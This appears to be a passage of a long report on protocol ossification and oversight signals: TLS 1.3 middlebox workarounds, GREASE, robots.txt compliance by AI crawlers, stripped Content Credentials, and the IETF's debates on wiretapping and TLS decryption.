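| Trial | Failures with TLS 1.2 | With undisguised TLS 1.3 | With disguised TLS 1.3 |
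|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Gmail, from February 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | Not tested |
| Firefox and Cloudflare, from February 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | Not tested |
| Firefox, November–December 2017 | 1.58% | 2.91% | 1.63% |
| Chrome, 2017 | 1.4% | Not given | 1.2% |

The rates vary because the companies tested different users and networks. An October 2017 message to the working group, *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, put the extra failures from undisguised TLS 1.3 at about 3.4% for Chrome, 1.5% for Firefox and almost none for Facebook. But in both trials of the disguise, the failure rate was about the same as for TLS 1.2, and Rescorla found no statistically significant difference.

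Adam Langley, one of the engineers behind Certificate Transparency, wrote on the blog ImperialViolet (2018) that misbehaving proxies had delayed TLS 1.3 by more than a year. Chrome then enabled the protocol by default in version 65, and Firefox did so in version 60. According to Cloudflare, TLS 1.3's share of connections to its customers' websites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to 5–6% soon afterwards.

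The disguise solved the problem without repairing the middleboxes. One participant on the working group's mailing list objected that vendors should adapt to the protocol, and that the change sent them the wrong message. The disguise also left clutter in the protocol. The current specification, Rescorla's *RFC 9846* (2026), still has an appendix on "Middlebox Compatibility Mode". The method suits a feature that can be made to look like traffic older equipment already accepts, but a new control often needs a field or message that such equipment does not recognize.

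### Regular use

Thomson and Pauly's main remedy is to use an extension mechanism from the start and keep using it. Email does this with header fields. Mail software needs them for basic delivery, and people keep inventing new ones, so a program that rejected unfamiliar fields would soon cause obvious problems.

Even when a field is used often, values that nobody sends can stop working. A browser usually tells a server which website it wants through a TLS extension called Server Name Indication. Its designers allowed for several types of name, but the IETF standardised only domain names. The extension is now in constant use, yet so many implementations handle it inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding another type of name.

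Engineers can sometimes restore a feature that has stopped working. The domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, has an extension mechanism called EDNS. Some servers could not handle EDNS, but other DNS software retried failed queries without it, so the servers' owners had little reason to fix them. In 2019, several DNS software makers and operators removed this workaround on an agreed "flag day". Thomson and Pauly say the change took an enormous coordination effort and made a small number of servers unreachable for most users. It was possible only because most of the system already used EDNS.

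### GREASE

Where there are no real extensions to send, software can send fake ones. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves a set of TLS values that will never have a meaning. A browser picks one at random and adds it to the list of options it offers. A correctly built server ignores the value and chooses a real option, while a faulty one breaks the connection, ideally during testing, before many copies are in use.

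Firefox applies the same idea to Encrypted Client Hello, a feature that hides from the network which website a user is opening. Mansfeld and Inden found that only about 0.3% of TLS connections used it in 2026, and that almost all the others carried a dummy version. A middlebox that blocked anything resembling the feature would therefore break nearly every Firefox connection. Even so, most website operators still don't support the real feature.

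GREASE tests only whether the recipient tolerates an unknown value, not whether it would handle a meaningful one correctly. It does not work for the old TLS rule of choosing the highest shared version. It also cannot reveal a fault tied to a number outside its reserved set. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) describes such a fault in Canon printers, whose web pages broke because TLS 1.3 had adopted extension number 40, which the printers' software already used for something else.

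Somebody also has to accept the failures that GREASE causes and trace them to the faulty product. A browser maker with hundreds of millions of users can do this, because server owners need to keep those users. The maker of a small program would probably lose customers instead. Thomson and Pauly say that GREASE has found faults in TLS, but nobody has proved its value more generally.

### Encryption

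Encryption prevents middleboxes from misinterpreting fields by making those fields unreadable to them. QUIC encrypts much of the control information that TCP leaves visible and protects the rest of its header from alteration. Thomson and Pauly call cryptography the only strong measure they recommend, since it entirely excludes uninvited equipment from the exchange.

Routers have to read and change the ECN field, so QUIC leaves it unencrypted and tests whether each path handles it correctly. The sender marks its first few packets, checks whether the recipient reports the right number of marks, and turns ECN off if the count is wrong. When Sander and colleagues scanned the web in 2023, fewer than 2% of the servers using QUIC passed this test.

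The servers themselves caused many of these failures. QUIC's specification requires software to report the marks if it can read them, but also describes software that deliberately does not support ECN. In the 2023 scan, 80% of servers reported no marks, and 11 of the 16 QUIC implementations in a public compatibility test did not support ECN. Encryption cannot fix a fault in the software that is supposed to receive the message, and Thomson and Pauly say such authorised participants are most often to blame. Encryption also cannot stop a platform from removing provenance data from uploaded photographs, because the platform is an authorised recipient.

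### The case for middleboxes

Middleboxes serve real security and management needs. A firewall that passes only traffic it can parse can stop attacks its maker did not foresee. Companies inspect traffic for malware and leaked documents, and mobile operators use proxies to speed up slow connections. Some of the products that broke TLS 1.3 were security tools. *Can I haz TLS 1.3 ?* (Böck, 2017) quotes a message from Rich Salz that describes such devices as failing closed, meaning they block what they cannot check. That may be the right policy for a bank's internal network.

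A middlebox can inspect traffic without breaking new protocols. Langley explained that a proxy can read a browser's first TLS message and decide whether to intercept the connection. If it intercepts, it must send the server its own message, listing only the features it supports. The server will then choose an older version of TLS, and the inspection can continue. Benjamin found that Cisco's Firepower device instead edited the browser's message, removing some unfamiliar items but passing on others, including the offer of TLS 1.3, which the device did not support.

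A protocol can also change when older devices reject new messages outright, provided they do so predictably. Software for the first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, discards any message with a different version number, as its specification requires. Later versions still spread because their designers knew how older devices would respond.

This section, like Thomson and Pauly's analysis, excludes networks that block unknown features on purpose. A company may have the right to decide what enters its network. When the blocked feature is itself a control, the network owner's oversight conflicts with the user's. Encryption settles that conflict in favour of the two endpoints, which is partly why some network operators objected to losing visibility under TLS 1.3.

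### Controls for emergencies

An emergency stop is unusually prone to ossification because a well-run system might go years without needing it. Suppose an operator can send a stop command through five gateways to jobs running on other companies' computers. If each gateway has a 95% chance of passing the command on, almost a quarter of the commands will never arrive, and nobody will find this out from everyday traffic.

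GREASE is a poor fit for the stop command. It tests whether software ignores values it does not recognise, but a recipient has to obey a stop command. Dummy commands could show that the gateways forward unfamiliar messages, but a recipient that ignored the real command would pass the same test.

Drills are much more informative. The operator could stop a few randomly chosen jobs every week, using the real command and the normal route, and check that they have halted. Some work is lost, but this is the only test that checks both whether the command arrives and whether the recipient acts on it. A drill on one network is weak evidence about another, so the operator has to include every recipient over time.

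The stop command should also use a mechanism that people rely on every day. Thomson and Pauly recommend having a few general extension points instead of many specialised ones, because ordinary use of a shared mechanism protects the rarer uses. The Sender Policy Framework, for example, lets a domain's owner list the servers allowed to send its email. Its designers put that list in an existing general-purpose DNS record because new record types were hard to deploy. A stop command could likewise be one value in the message that already pauses, resumes and cancels jobs. The operator would still need the drills, since Server Name Indication shows that even a frequently used field can have values that do not work.

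Encryption and a digital signature can prevent the gateways from altering the command unnoticed, but a gateway can still discard it, so the operator needs confirmation from the recipient. QUIC's test for ECN is a useful model, except that QUIC continues without ECN if the test fails. A job should not start if its stop command fails a test.

The most reliable design reverses the default, so that a job runs only while it keeps receiving permission. The operator stops the job by not renewing the permission, and a faulty gateway that discards renewals stops it too. With the same five gateways, jobs would halt for no apparent reason on the first day, and somebody would have to fix the fault. However, every network failure can also interrupt healthy work. Operators tired of false stops may lengthen the time between renewals or switch off the check, and either change weakens the control.

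## robots.txt and Content Credentials: signals ignored by crawlers and removed by platforms

A robots.txt file is a website owner's request to automated programs, usually to stay out of parts of the site. Search engines followed these requests voluntarily for decades because it suited them, but compliance weakened when AI companies began to collect pages for other purposes. Content Credentials are signed records that show where an image or video came from and whether AI helped to make it. AI companies attach them to what their models produce, but social media platforms then remove them, including platforms whose owners help to run the coalition behind the standard.

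### How a robots.txt file works

Martijn Koster, who ran a website, created the robots.txt format in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his server. Crawlers are programs that follow links from page to page and download what they find, usually for a search engine. The format spread informally for more than 20 years before the IETF published it as a standard in September 2022, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. Three of the four authors worked at Google.

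The file is plain text at a fixed address on the site. A newspaper might publish this one:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

Each crawler looks for the group of rules under its own name and uses the `*` group if it finds none. ExampleBot should stay away from the whole site. Any other crawler may read everything outside the archive. It may also read the free part of the archive, because the longest rule that matches an address applies.

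Under the protocol, a crawler that downloads robots.txt MUST follow every rule it can parse. If a server error prevents the download, the crawler MUST treat the whole site as off limits, but if the server replies that the file does not exist, the crawler MAY read anything. The specification's introduction says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The MUSTs define what following the protocol means, but the crawler's operator decides whether to follow it. Koster and colleagues advise owners who need real protection to use something like a password, since listing a private folder in robots.txt tells everyone where it is.

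Operators also choose their crawlers' names. A site owner can write a robots.txt rule for a specific crawler only if they know its name, and the rule can work only if the crawler identifies itself by that name.

### Why search engines complied and what AI changed

Search engines needed pages to index, and websites gained visitors from the results. A search engine that ignored robots.txt would have annoyed the sites it depended on, often for pages not worth indexing. Search engines also lost little by complying, because most site owners wanted to appear in the results. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises an earlier study of more than 7,500 sites, which found that they more often allowed popular search crawlers such as Google's and Yahoo's.

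A company that collects a site's text to train an AI model may never send that site a visitor. Search has changed too, since Google now often puts an AI-written summary above its links. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits with a summary. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and some of it may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary. Still, publishers could reasonably conclude that they were getting less in return for their pages.

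Many websites have used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt*, such restrictions were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of the text in large collections of web pages, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, reports that about half of 509 publisher sites blocked no AI crawlers, while 24% blocked more than 20 by name.

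As these long lists show, an owner can name programs and addresses in robots.txt but cannot write "search is fine, training is not". If a company uses one crawler for both, the owner has to accept both or refuse both, and refusing means losing search traffic. In June 2026, the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reported that Google would offer the setting worldwide, but that publishers doubted how much it would protect them when fewer people click through to any site.

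### Fetches made for a user

AI assistants and agents also open web pages while working on a user's request. AI companies argue that this isn't crawling, because a person asked for the page, just as they would by typing its address into a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt first.

The standard partly supports this argument. It addresses crawlers, and its example is a search engine that follows links recursively to build an index. A program that only opens the address its user pasted into a chat doesn't do this. But the standard also describes crawlers broadly, as "automatic clients". An agent that runs its own search, opens 20 pages and returns a paragraph has chosen those pages itself. The site bears the load of 20 visits, perhaps without any person ever seeing it. Comparing the agent to a browser is reasonable when the user pastes the address, but less so as the agent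 makes more of the choices.

The IETF has not settled how far the duty to respect a site's preferences extends. In April 2026, participants in its work on AI preferences worried that users could get around a site's robots.txt by pasting addresses directly into a model, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). They discussed a category that would separate automatic retrieval from material a user supplies. A summary of the group's November 2025 meetings, which the IETF generated with AI, records that nobody could say where the duty ends when an agent passes what it reads to another company's system.

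### Which bots comply

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance by making the rules stricter in steps, from a request to wait between page loads to a ban on the whole site. Under the complete ban, a compliant bot should fetch only robots.txt itself, so the study scored each bot by the share of its requests that went to that file, with 1 meaning full compliance.

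Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. The incentives would predict this, since obeying a delay only slows a bot down, while obeying a ban leaves it with no data. This is a problem for publishers, because the ban matters more to them than the delay. Crawlers run by search-optimisation companies, which help websites rank higher in search results, complied the most. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied almost as much, which surprised the researchers because the press had often reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt. Compliance varied widely between individual bots, and their operators' public promises did not reliably predict it.

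*Is Misinformation More Open?* summarises two other studies with similar findings. One found that the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt. The other found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some of the violations to spoofing, in which a program uses a well-known crawler's name. Spoofing can make OpenAI or Google look less compliant in a site's logs than they are. The logs can also undercount violations by AI companies in general, because a bot that pretends to be an ordinary browser may not be counted as a bot.

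Most of the evidence suggests that the best-known AI crawlers usually follow robots.txt, that many others follow it selectively, and that site owners cannot reliably tell which crawlers do which. Owners who want more than a request can use paywalls or block crawlers by network address, as the *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes. Those measures work without the crawler's cooperation, but they take more effort, and a crude block can also shut out archives and researchers.

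### What the IETF could not agree on

The IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, in January 2025 to write a vocabulary for stating how others may use a page and a way to attach those statements to it, for example in robots.txt. Both documents were due in August 2025. That September, the deadline moved to August 2026, according to the group's official record, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

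The delay followed a failed last call, the final request for objections before a draft leaves a working group. Several participants objected to the whole approach, arguing that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so a rule against using AI with a page resembles a rule against using Python with it. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) accepted much of this criticism. Search engines, for instance, now use AI at many stages even when they show only a list of links. The group started over with categories based on what someone does with a page.

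| Proposed category | Where it stood by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training AI models | Close to agreement, with some wording still open |
| Search | Mostly agreed, for links and short excerpts but not summaries |
| Use in AI answers | Still in dispute |
| All automated processing | Dropped after no consensus in November 2025 |

Supporters of the broad category, automated processing, wanted a way to refuse uses nobody had thought of yet. Opponents pointed out that it would also cover screen readers, captioning and other tools that disabled people rely on. A publisher who refused automated processing to keep out an AI company might unintentionally make a page harder for a blind reader to use.

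Training was easier, but the group still had to decide which models counted. In April 2026, one option covered only models that could generate content or were designed to. Some participants feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for something else and later uses it to generate text. Those in the room preferred a broader definition. The August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), returned to generative models but tried to close that loophole by defining them by their use rather than their makers' intent. It also let search companies train models on pages whose owners allow search, as long as the companies use those models only for search.

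The hardest dispute was over AI answers, which a system writes from pages it looks up when a user asks a question. Publishers at a March 2026 meeting called this the central issue, according to IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials*. In April, they said that such answers were replacing search traffic and could damage their reputations, for example by combining several recipes into one that does not work. One participant replied that trying to control how others use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) had already reported irreconcilable positions on this category after a July 2025 meeting. Paul Keller of Open Future co-edits the vocabulary.

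This resembles the fight over what "tracking" meant in Do Not Track, and AIPREF has also avoided saying what recipients must do. Under the August draft, anyone who receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow". Legal force may still come from elsewhere, since companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting machine-readable preferences. Some participants wanted narrow categories because they expected European regulators to treat the result as binding. Keller disputed that EU law made any of it mandatory. The prospect of enforcement made the definitions matter more to participants, which is one reason the group has taken so long to write a voluntary vocabulary.

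### The shared training signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use where robots.txt normally names a crawler. A site with these lines asks every participating company not to train on anything except the site's press kit. The made-up name contains only characters that the 2022 standard permits, so an older crawler should read the group as instructions for another bot and ignore it. TLS 1.3 used a similar disguise to get through old equipment.

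Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year. OpenAI expects to implement it within months, and Anthropic has started work. By the end of October, none of the four had said it was already reading the signal. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older labels, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs, so sites that rely on them will lose their protection unless they switch.

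The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. The status page for Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* describes it as one person's submission, and Kelley works at Anthropic. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks it may become the de facto standard anyway because of who has promised to support it. Cooper's main criticism is that the signal covers only training. The two companies that run nearly all of web search could have offered an equally simple way to allow search and refuse training, and the industry has meanwhile turned to answering questions from live pages. Google is a partial exception, because its version of the signal will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages.

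OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the scheme a "voluntary effort". The scheme has a better chance than Do Not Track had, because the companies that must honour the signal also chose it. But they could also choose a signal that leaves out much of what publishers were asking for.

### How Content Credentials are attached and lost

Publishers can also put an AI opt-out in an image file's metadata, so that it is copied along with the image. IPTC lists several such labels. Like Content Credentials, they depend on every website and app that handles the image to preserve the metadata.

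The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard for Content Credentials. Six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began the work in 2021. A record can name the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it and any AI system involved, as PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) explains. When an AI image generator makes a picture, it attaches the record in roughly this way:

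1. It writes a list of statements, such as the name of the tool and the fact that AI generated the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the list.
3. It signs the list with a private key and stores the result in the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer.

Anyone with suitable software can then check the signature and recalculate the hash. If somebody has changed the picture or the statements, the check fails.

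These records are hard to alter without detection but very easy to delete, so they are tamperproof, as news reports often call them, only in a narrow sense. A screenshot creates a new file without the record. Re-encoding, which compresses a picture again to save space, changes the data behind the hash, and much of the software that does it also discards the record. A missing record raises no suspicion because billions of pictures never had one. Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because browsers expect every public certificate to carry proof of logging.

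### What happened to labelled files on social media

In October 2025, *The Washington Post* made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, according to the Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to open. The test used only one video, but the same result on all eight platforms is unlikely to be a coincidence.

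The news outlet Indicator ran two larger audits on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It counted visible labels, so a platform could do well even if it deleted the underlying record.

| Audit | What the testers posted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 0 kept the record, 1 showed a notice |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
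| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos on 5 platforms | From 67% labelled on LinkedIn and Pinterest to 14% of images on Instagram |

In the second audit, YouTube labelled about half of the material, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Indicator also found that Google's tools were attaching C2PA data more consistently. The files came from well-known AI tools, and the testers did not try to hide anything. Labelling rates would presumably be lower for deliberate deception, since a deceiver can take a screenshot first.

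### Accident, cost and choice

Some labels go missing because companies use different formats. IPTC examined the March results and found that Meta's image generator marked its pictures with an older IPTC field, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. Instagram recognised some of Meta's pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they do not read that field. This is closer to the accidents behind protocol ossification than to a refusal, and each platform could fix it by reading one more field. But Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee and could have attached C2PA records as well.

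Cost explains more of the removal. Platforms compress nearly every upload to save bandwidth, and the original signature cannot match the compressed version. Make Influence, a marketing company, reports that in June 2026 the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, called it unrealistic to expect every step from camera to screen to preserve these records. Instagram can read a record at upload and show a label, but someone who downloads the picture gets a file with no record. A platform could sign a new record for the compressed version, but it would have to build and run a system to do that.

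Platforms can read the record before they compress a file, so compression cannot explain why they fail to show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the record but sometimes use it only internally. In the first audit, TikTok labelled videos made with its own AI tool but none made with other companies' tools. The wide gap between Pinterest and Instagram also suggests different priorities, since both had access to the same public standard. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

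Google told the *Post* that adoption would take time, and Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator that labelling was still in progress. The improvement between the audits partly supports them, except in Instagram's case. TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Membership has been a poor predictor of whether platforms keep Content Credentials, though, since Google, Meta and Microsoft were all on that committee when their platforms removed the *Post*'s record.

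Companies are also developing labels that do not depend on a record in the file. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) notes that YouTube began in 2026 to label some realistic AI videos automatically when their creators had not disclosed the use of AI. TikTok has released a preview of a detector that combines C2PA data with invisible watermarks, which are patterns in the picture or sound itself. These patterns can survive compression that destroys a separate record. However, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) reports that TikTok's tool looks for content from its parent company's products, so a person with an unknown video might have to try several companies' detectors.

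### The privacy case for removing metadata

A record of where a picture came from can reveal who made it. Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to journalists anonymously. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed her editing software, which supports C2PA because her distributors require it. The footage could expose her even though she never used AI.

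WITNESS raises this concern even though it generally supports transparency about AI. The filmmaker is safer on a platform that deletes all metadata than on one that preserves all of it. But the platform can still read the record before deleting it, so deletion hides her name only from other users. She would be better protected if her software asked before writing her name into the file. Privacy is a good reason to delete personal details, but a platform could do that and still keep the statement that AI made a picture, so privacy is a weak reason for showing no label.

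### Marking rules in the EU and California

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Ball points out that a provider can comply fully while a person who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing, because the mark is meant for software. The rule also applies only to providers, not to the platforms that carry their output, so it does little to stop platforms from removing marks on upload.

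A California law that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 also requires large platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available". As signed, its platform rules start on 1 January 2027 and forbid platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets a widely adopted standard, to the extent technically feasible. The ban covers data about the device or AI system but not data that could reasonably identify a user, which should help people like the filmmaker. Platforms that compress every upload may argue that they can't feasibly preserve a valid signature, but they will find it harder to claim they didn't know the data was there, since many of them already read it.

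## Interception features: oversight that the IETF declined to standardise

A standards body can also leave out an oversight feature on purpose. In 2000, the IETF decided not to build wiretapping requirements into its standards. In 2018, it declined to adopt a feature that would have let banks keep decrypting traffic on their own networks. Both would have helped companies meet legal duties, but critics argued they would also help attackers.

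### The wiretapping policy of 2000

In 1999, some members of an IETF working group on internet telephony brought up wiretapping. Makers of telephone equipment already built interception features, often because the law required them, and some telephone standards bodies had standardised such features. The IETF, which had never done so, opened a mailing list for the debate, and the list attracted nearly 500 subscribers. The opening message, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, raised perhaps the best argument for taking on the work, which was that if interception had to exist, the IETF might make it more secure than anyone else would, with a reliable record of its use.

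At the meeting that followed, 29 people spoke. Many opposed the idea and very few strongly supported it, but a sizable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands. The IETF (2000) then decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. One reason was that interception laws differ between countries, so an international body was the wrong place to implement them.

The other main reason was security. A wiretap has to work without alerting its target, so users of a system that contains one can't tell whether it is switched on, and the system can't guarantee privacy to anybody. Adding a wiretap also makes the system more complex, and therefore more likely to have flaws. The IETF concluded that a wiretapping function makes a system less secure even when nobody is using it.

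The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was moral, and it encouraged companies to publish their interception designs so that others could find the weaknesses. Cisco published its design as an informational RFC in October 2004, with a note from the IETF's steering group that such designs were a matter for vendors, not for IETF standards. Fred Baker, one of the RFC's three authors, had chaired the IETF when it adopted its policy of not standardising interception features. Baker (2005) later pointed network operators to the RFC in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*.

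### Pervasive monitoring as an attack

The IETF went further after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US government surveillance in 2013. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded its consensus that protocol designers should, where they can, make mass surveillance much more expensive or infeasible. The document uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that subverts the intent of the communicating parties without their agreement. The term applies whatever the motive, because criminals, spy agencies and advertisers can all use the same techniques, and a protocol cannot stop one while admitting another.

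But the document says that making networks unmanageable is "not an acceptable outcome". It says that some monitoring is useful, such as spam filtering and Certificate Transparency, and that a balance should emerge from real cases. The most contentious case was TLS 1.3, the encryption protocol that had trouble with middleboxes.

### Why TLS 1.3 stopped passive decryption

Earlier versions of TLS offered RSA key exchange, in which the client, such as a browser, generated a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it to the server. Anyone with the server's private key could recover the secret and read the connection. Many banks used this for passive decryption, giving a copy of the private key to monitoring devices that decrypted a copy of the traffic. The devices were not in the traffic's path, so a failed device did not interrupt the service.

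The same property helped thieves. Someone who had recorded years of traffic and then stole the private key could read all of it.

TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange and relies mainly on ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, in which both sides create new keys for each connection. Here is the calculation with unrealistically small numbers:

1. Both sides know the numbers 5 and 23, which are public.
2. The client picks a private number, 6. It calculates 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
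3. The server picks 3, calculates 5³ in the same way and sends 10.
4. The client calculates 10⁶ and the server calculates 8³. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 6, which is their shared secret.

An eavesdropper sees 8 and 10 but not the private numbers, and can't work them out if the numbers are of realistic size. The two sides then discard their private numbers. The server's long-term key now only proves its identity, so a monitoring device with a copy of that key can't decrypt the traffic. A thief who steals the key later can't decrypt it either, which is called forward secrecy. TLS 1.2 had offered forward secrecy as an option, according to EFF.

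### The banks' case

On 22 September 2016, Kennedy, of the financial industry group BITS, asked the TLS working group to delay the standard until it had a workable solution. BITS represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. These companies used decrypted traffic to detect fraud, malware and stolen data, and to trace faults through many layers of equipment.

Their strongest argument was about supervising their own staff. US law requires financial companies to keep the communications of some employees, such as brokers, in case of an investigation. A company could install monitoring software on the broker's computer instead, but the broker controls that computer and may be the person under suspicion.

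Fenter (2018), in *Why Enterprises Need Out-of-Band TLS Decryption*, added that a company's servers already decrypt the same customer data several times in its own data centre. On this view, one more decryption by the same company does not invade anyone's privacy. Fenter and others also explained why the usual alternatives were inadequate:

| Alternative | The operators' objection |
|---|---|
| Decrypt and re-encrypt traffic at devices in its path | Each device adds 1–3 milliseconds per packet and can interrupt the service, and a company might need thousands |
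| Export the key for every connection | A large company would have to distribute billions of keys, some of them in real time |
| Monitor the computers at each end | Malware or a dishonest employee can interfere |
| Rely on server logs | Programmers cannot predict every fault that they will need to trace |
| Keep using TLS 1.2 | Software makers and regulators will eventually abandon it |

The rules Fenter cites require banks to detect intrusions and report insider abuse, but he presents passive decryption as one tool for doing so, which weakens the legal case for it. The dispute was therefore mostly about cost and reliability. EFF argued that companies could log data on their own servers and leave out passwords and other details that nobody should keep. It also warned that public websites might adopt a weaker option, by accident or on purpose, and expose the data of billions of people.

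The banks had also arrived late, about a dozen versions after RSA key exchange was removed from the draft. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) said no to Kennedy's request, explaining, "We're trying to build a more secure internet."

### Two proposals for TLS 1.3

In July 2017, a group that included Fenter and the cryptographer Matthew Green proposed that a server reuse one Diffie-Hellman key for many connections. In the example above, the server would always pick 3 and give that number to its monitoring devices. When a new client sent 17, a device could calculate 17³, divide by 23 and take the remainder, 14, which is the new shared secret. Clients would need no changes, but they would not know that anyone else could read the connection. At a meeting in Prague that month, the chairs asked people to hum for or against working on the problem, a common way to gauge opinion at the IETF. Housley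 (2017) reported that the room was evenly split.

Critics wanted clients to have a say, and two of them suggested an opt-in. Housley and Droms (2018), in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, turned this into a new proposal:

1. The company creates a key pair for monitoring. It gives the public key to the server and the private key to its monitoring devices.
2. A client that agrees to monitoring includes an empty extension in its first message.
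3. If the server also agrees, it encrypts the connection's secrets so that only a holder of the monitoring key can recover them, and adds the result to its reply.
4. A monitoring device recovers the secrets and decrypts the connection.

The server MUST NOT send the secrets unless the client has offered the extension. The extension was safer than the old practice in one respect, because a device with the monitoring key could not impersonate the server in a new connection. But the client learned only that somebody else could read its traffic, not who. Housley and Droms acknowledged that nothing in the extension limited who could receive the private key.

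The 2000 policy did not settle the matter, because it defined wiretapping as interception that neither the sender nor the recipient knows about, and under both proposals the server's owner knew.

### No consensus in March 2018

The working group discussed the opt-in on 19 March 2018. The IETF's minutes (2018) record an objection that governments could require operators to hand over monitoring keys. The extension was also sent unencrypted, so a network could see which clients had agreed to monitoring. A government that controlled a country's internet connections could block clients that had not agreed, which would make the opt-in compulsory in practice.

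One supporter, Paul (2017), had already replied that a government with that much power would choose a more effective method, such as forcing people to trust its own certificate authority, which would let it intercept every connection without any server's help. This reply is convincing for the most powerful governments but less so for weaker ones, which might find it easier to demand a feature that software already contained than to impose a new one.

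Kathleen Moriarty, a former IETF security area director, asked whether the authors could restrict the feature to connections between servers in a data centre. They did not think so, because some companies needed to monitor clients elsewhere, such as payment terminals in shops. This weakened their case, since the proposal's title and much of its justification concerned data centres. Other participants wanted a formal security analysis before adoption, or doubted that browser makers would implement the extension.

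The meeting ended without consensus to adopt the proposal. One participant argued in a mailing-list thread that day, *the IETF participant choice* (2018), that the request was premature because nobody had properly analysed the claim that the alternatives cost too much.

Deadlock helped the supporters of strong encryption, because the draft of TLS 1.3 already excluded RSA key exchange and the banks needed agreement to add an interception feature. In the Do Not Track negotiations, deadlock had instead helped the companies that wanted to keep tracking people.

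### ETSI's variant

Supporters of monitoring had another venue in ETSI, a European standards body with more than 850 member organisations. By 2017, ETSI had begun work on protocols for middleboxes, and in October 2018 it published Enterprise TLS (eTLS), a variant of TLS 1.3 that ETSI (2018) described as "created by industry, for industry". Stephen Farrell, co-author of the IETF's statement on pervasive monitoring, accused ETSI of collecting proposals that the IETF had rejected as insecure (Farrell, 2018, *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*).

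ETSI chose the reused key from the 2017 proposal rather than the later opt-in. Its revised *Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019) adds a notice to the server's certificate describing who may be able to read the connection. An ordinary TLS 1.3 client works without reading this notice, and a client that does read it can only accept the monitoring or disconnect. An annex lets the server omit the notice if the client's operator has learned of the monitoring another way, such as from a company's acceptable use policy.

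| Method | Who has to agree | What the protocol tells the client |
|---|---|---|
| RSA key exchange, TLS 1.2 and earlier | The server's owner | Nothing about monitoring |
| Reused key, 2017 proposal | The server's owner | Nothing about monitoring |
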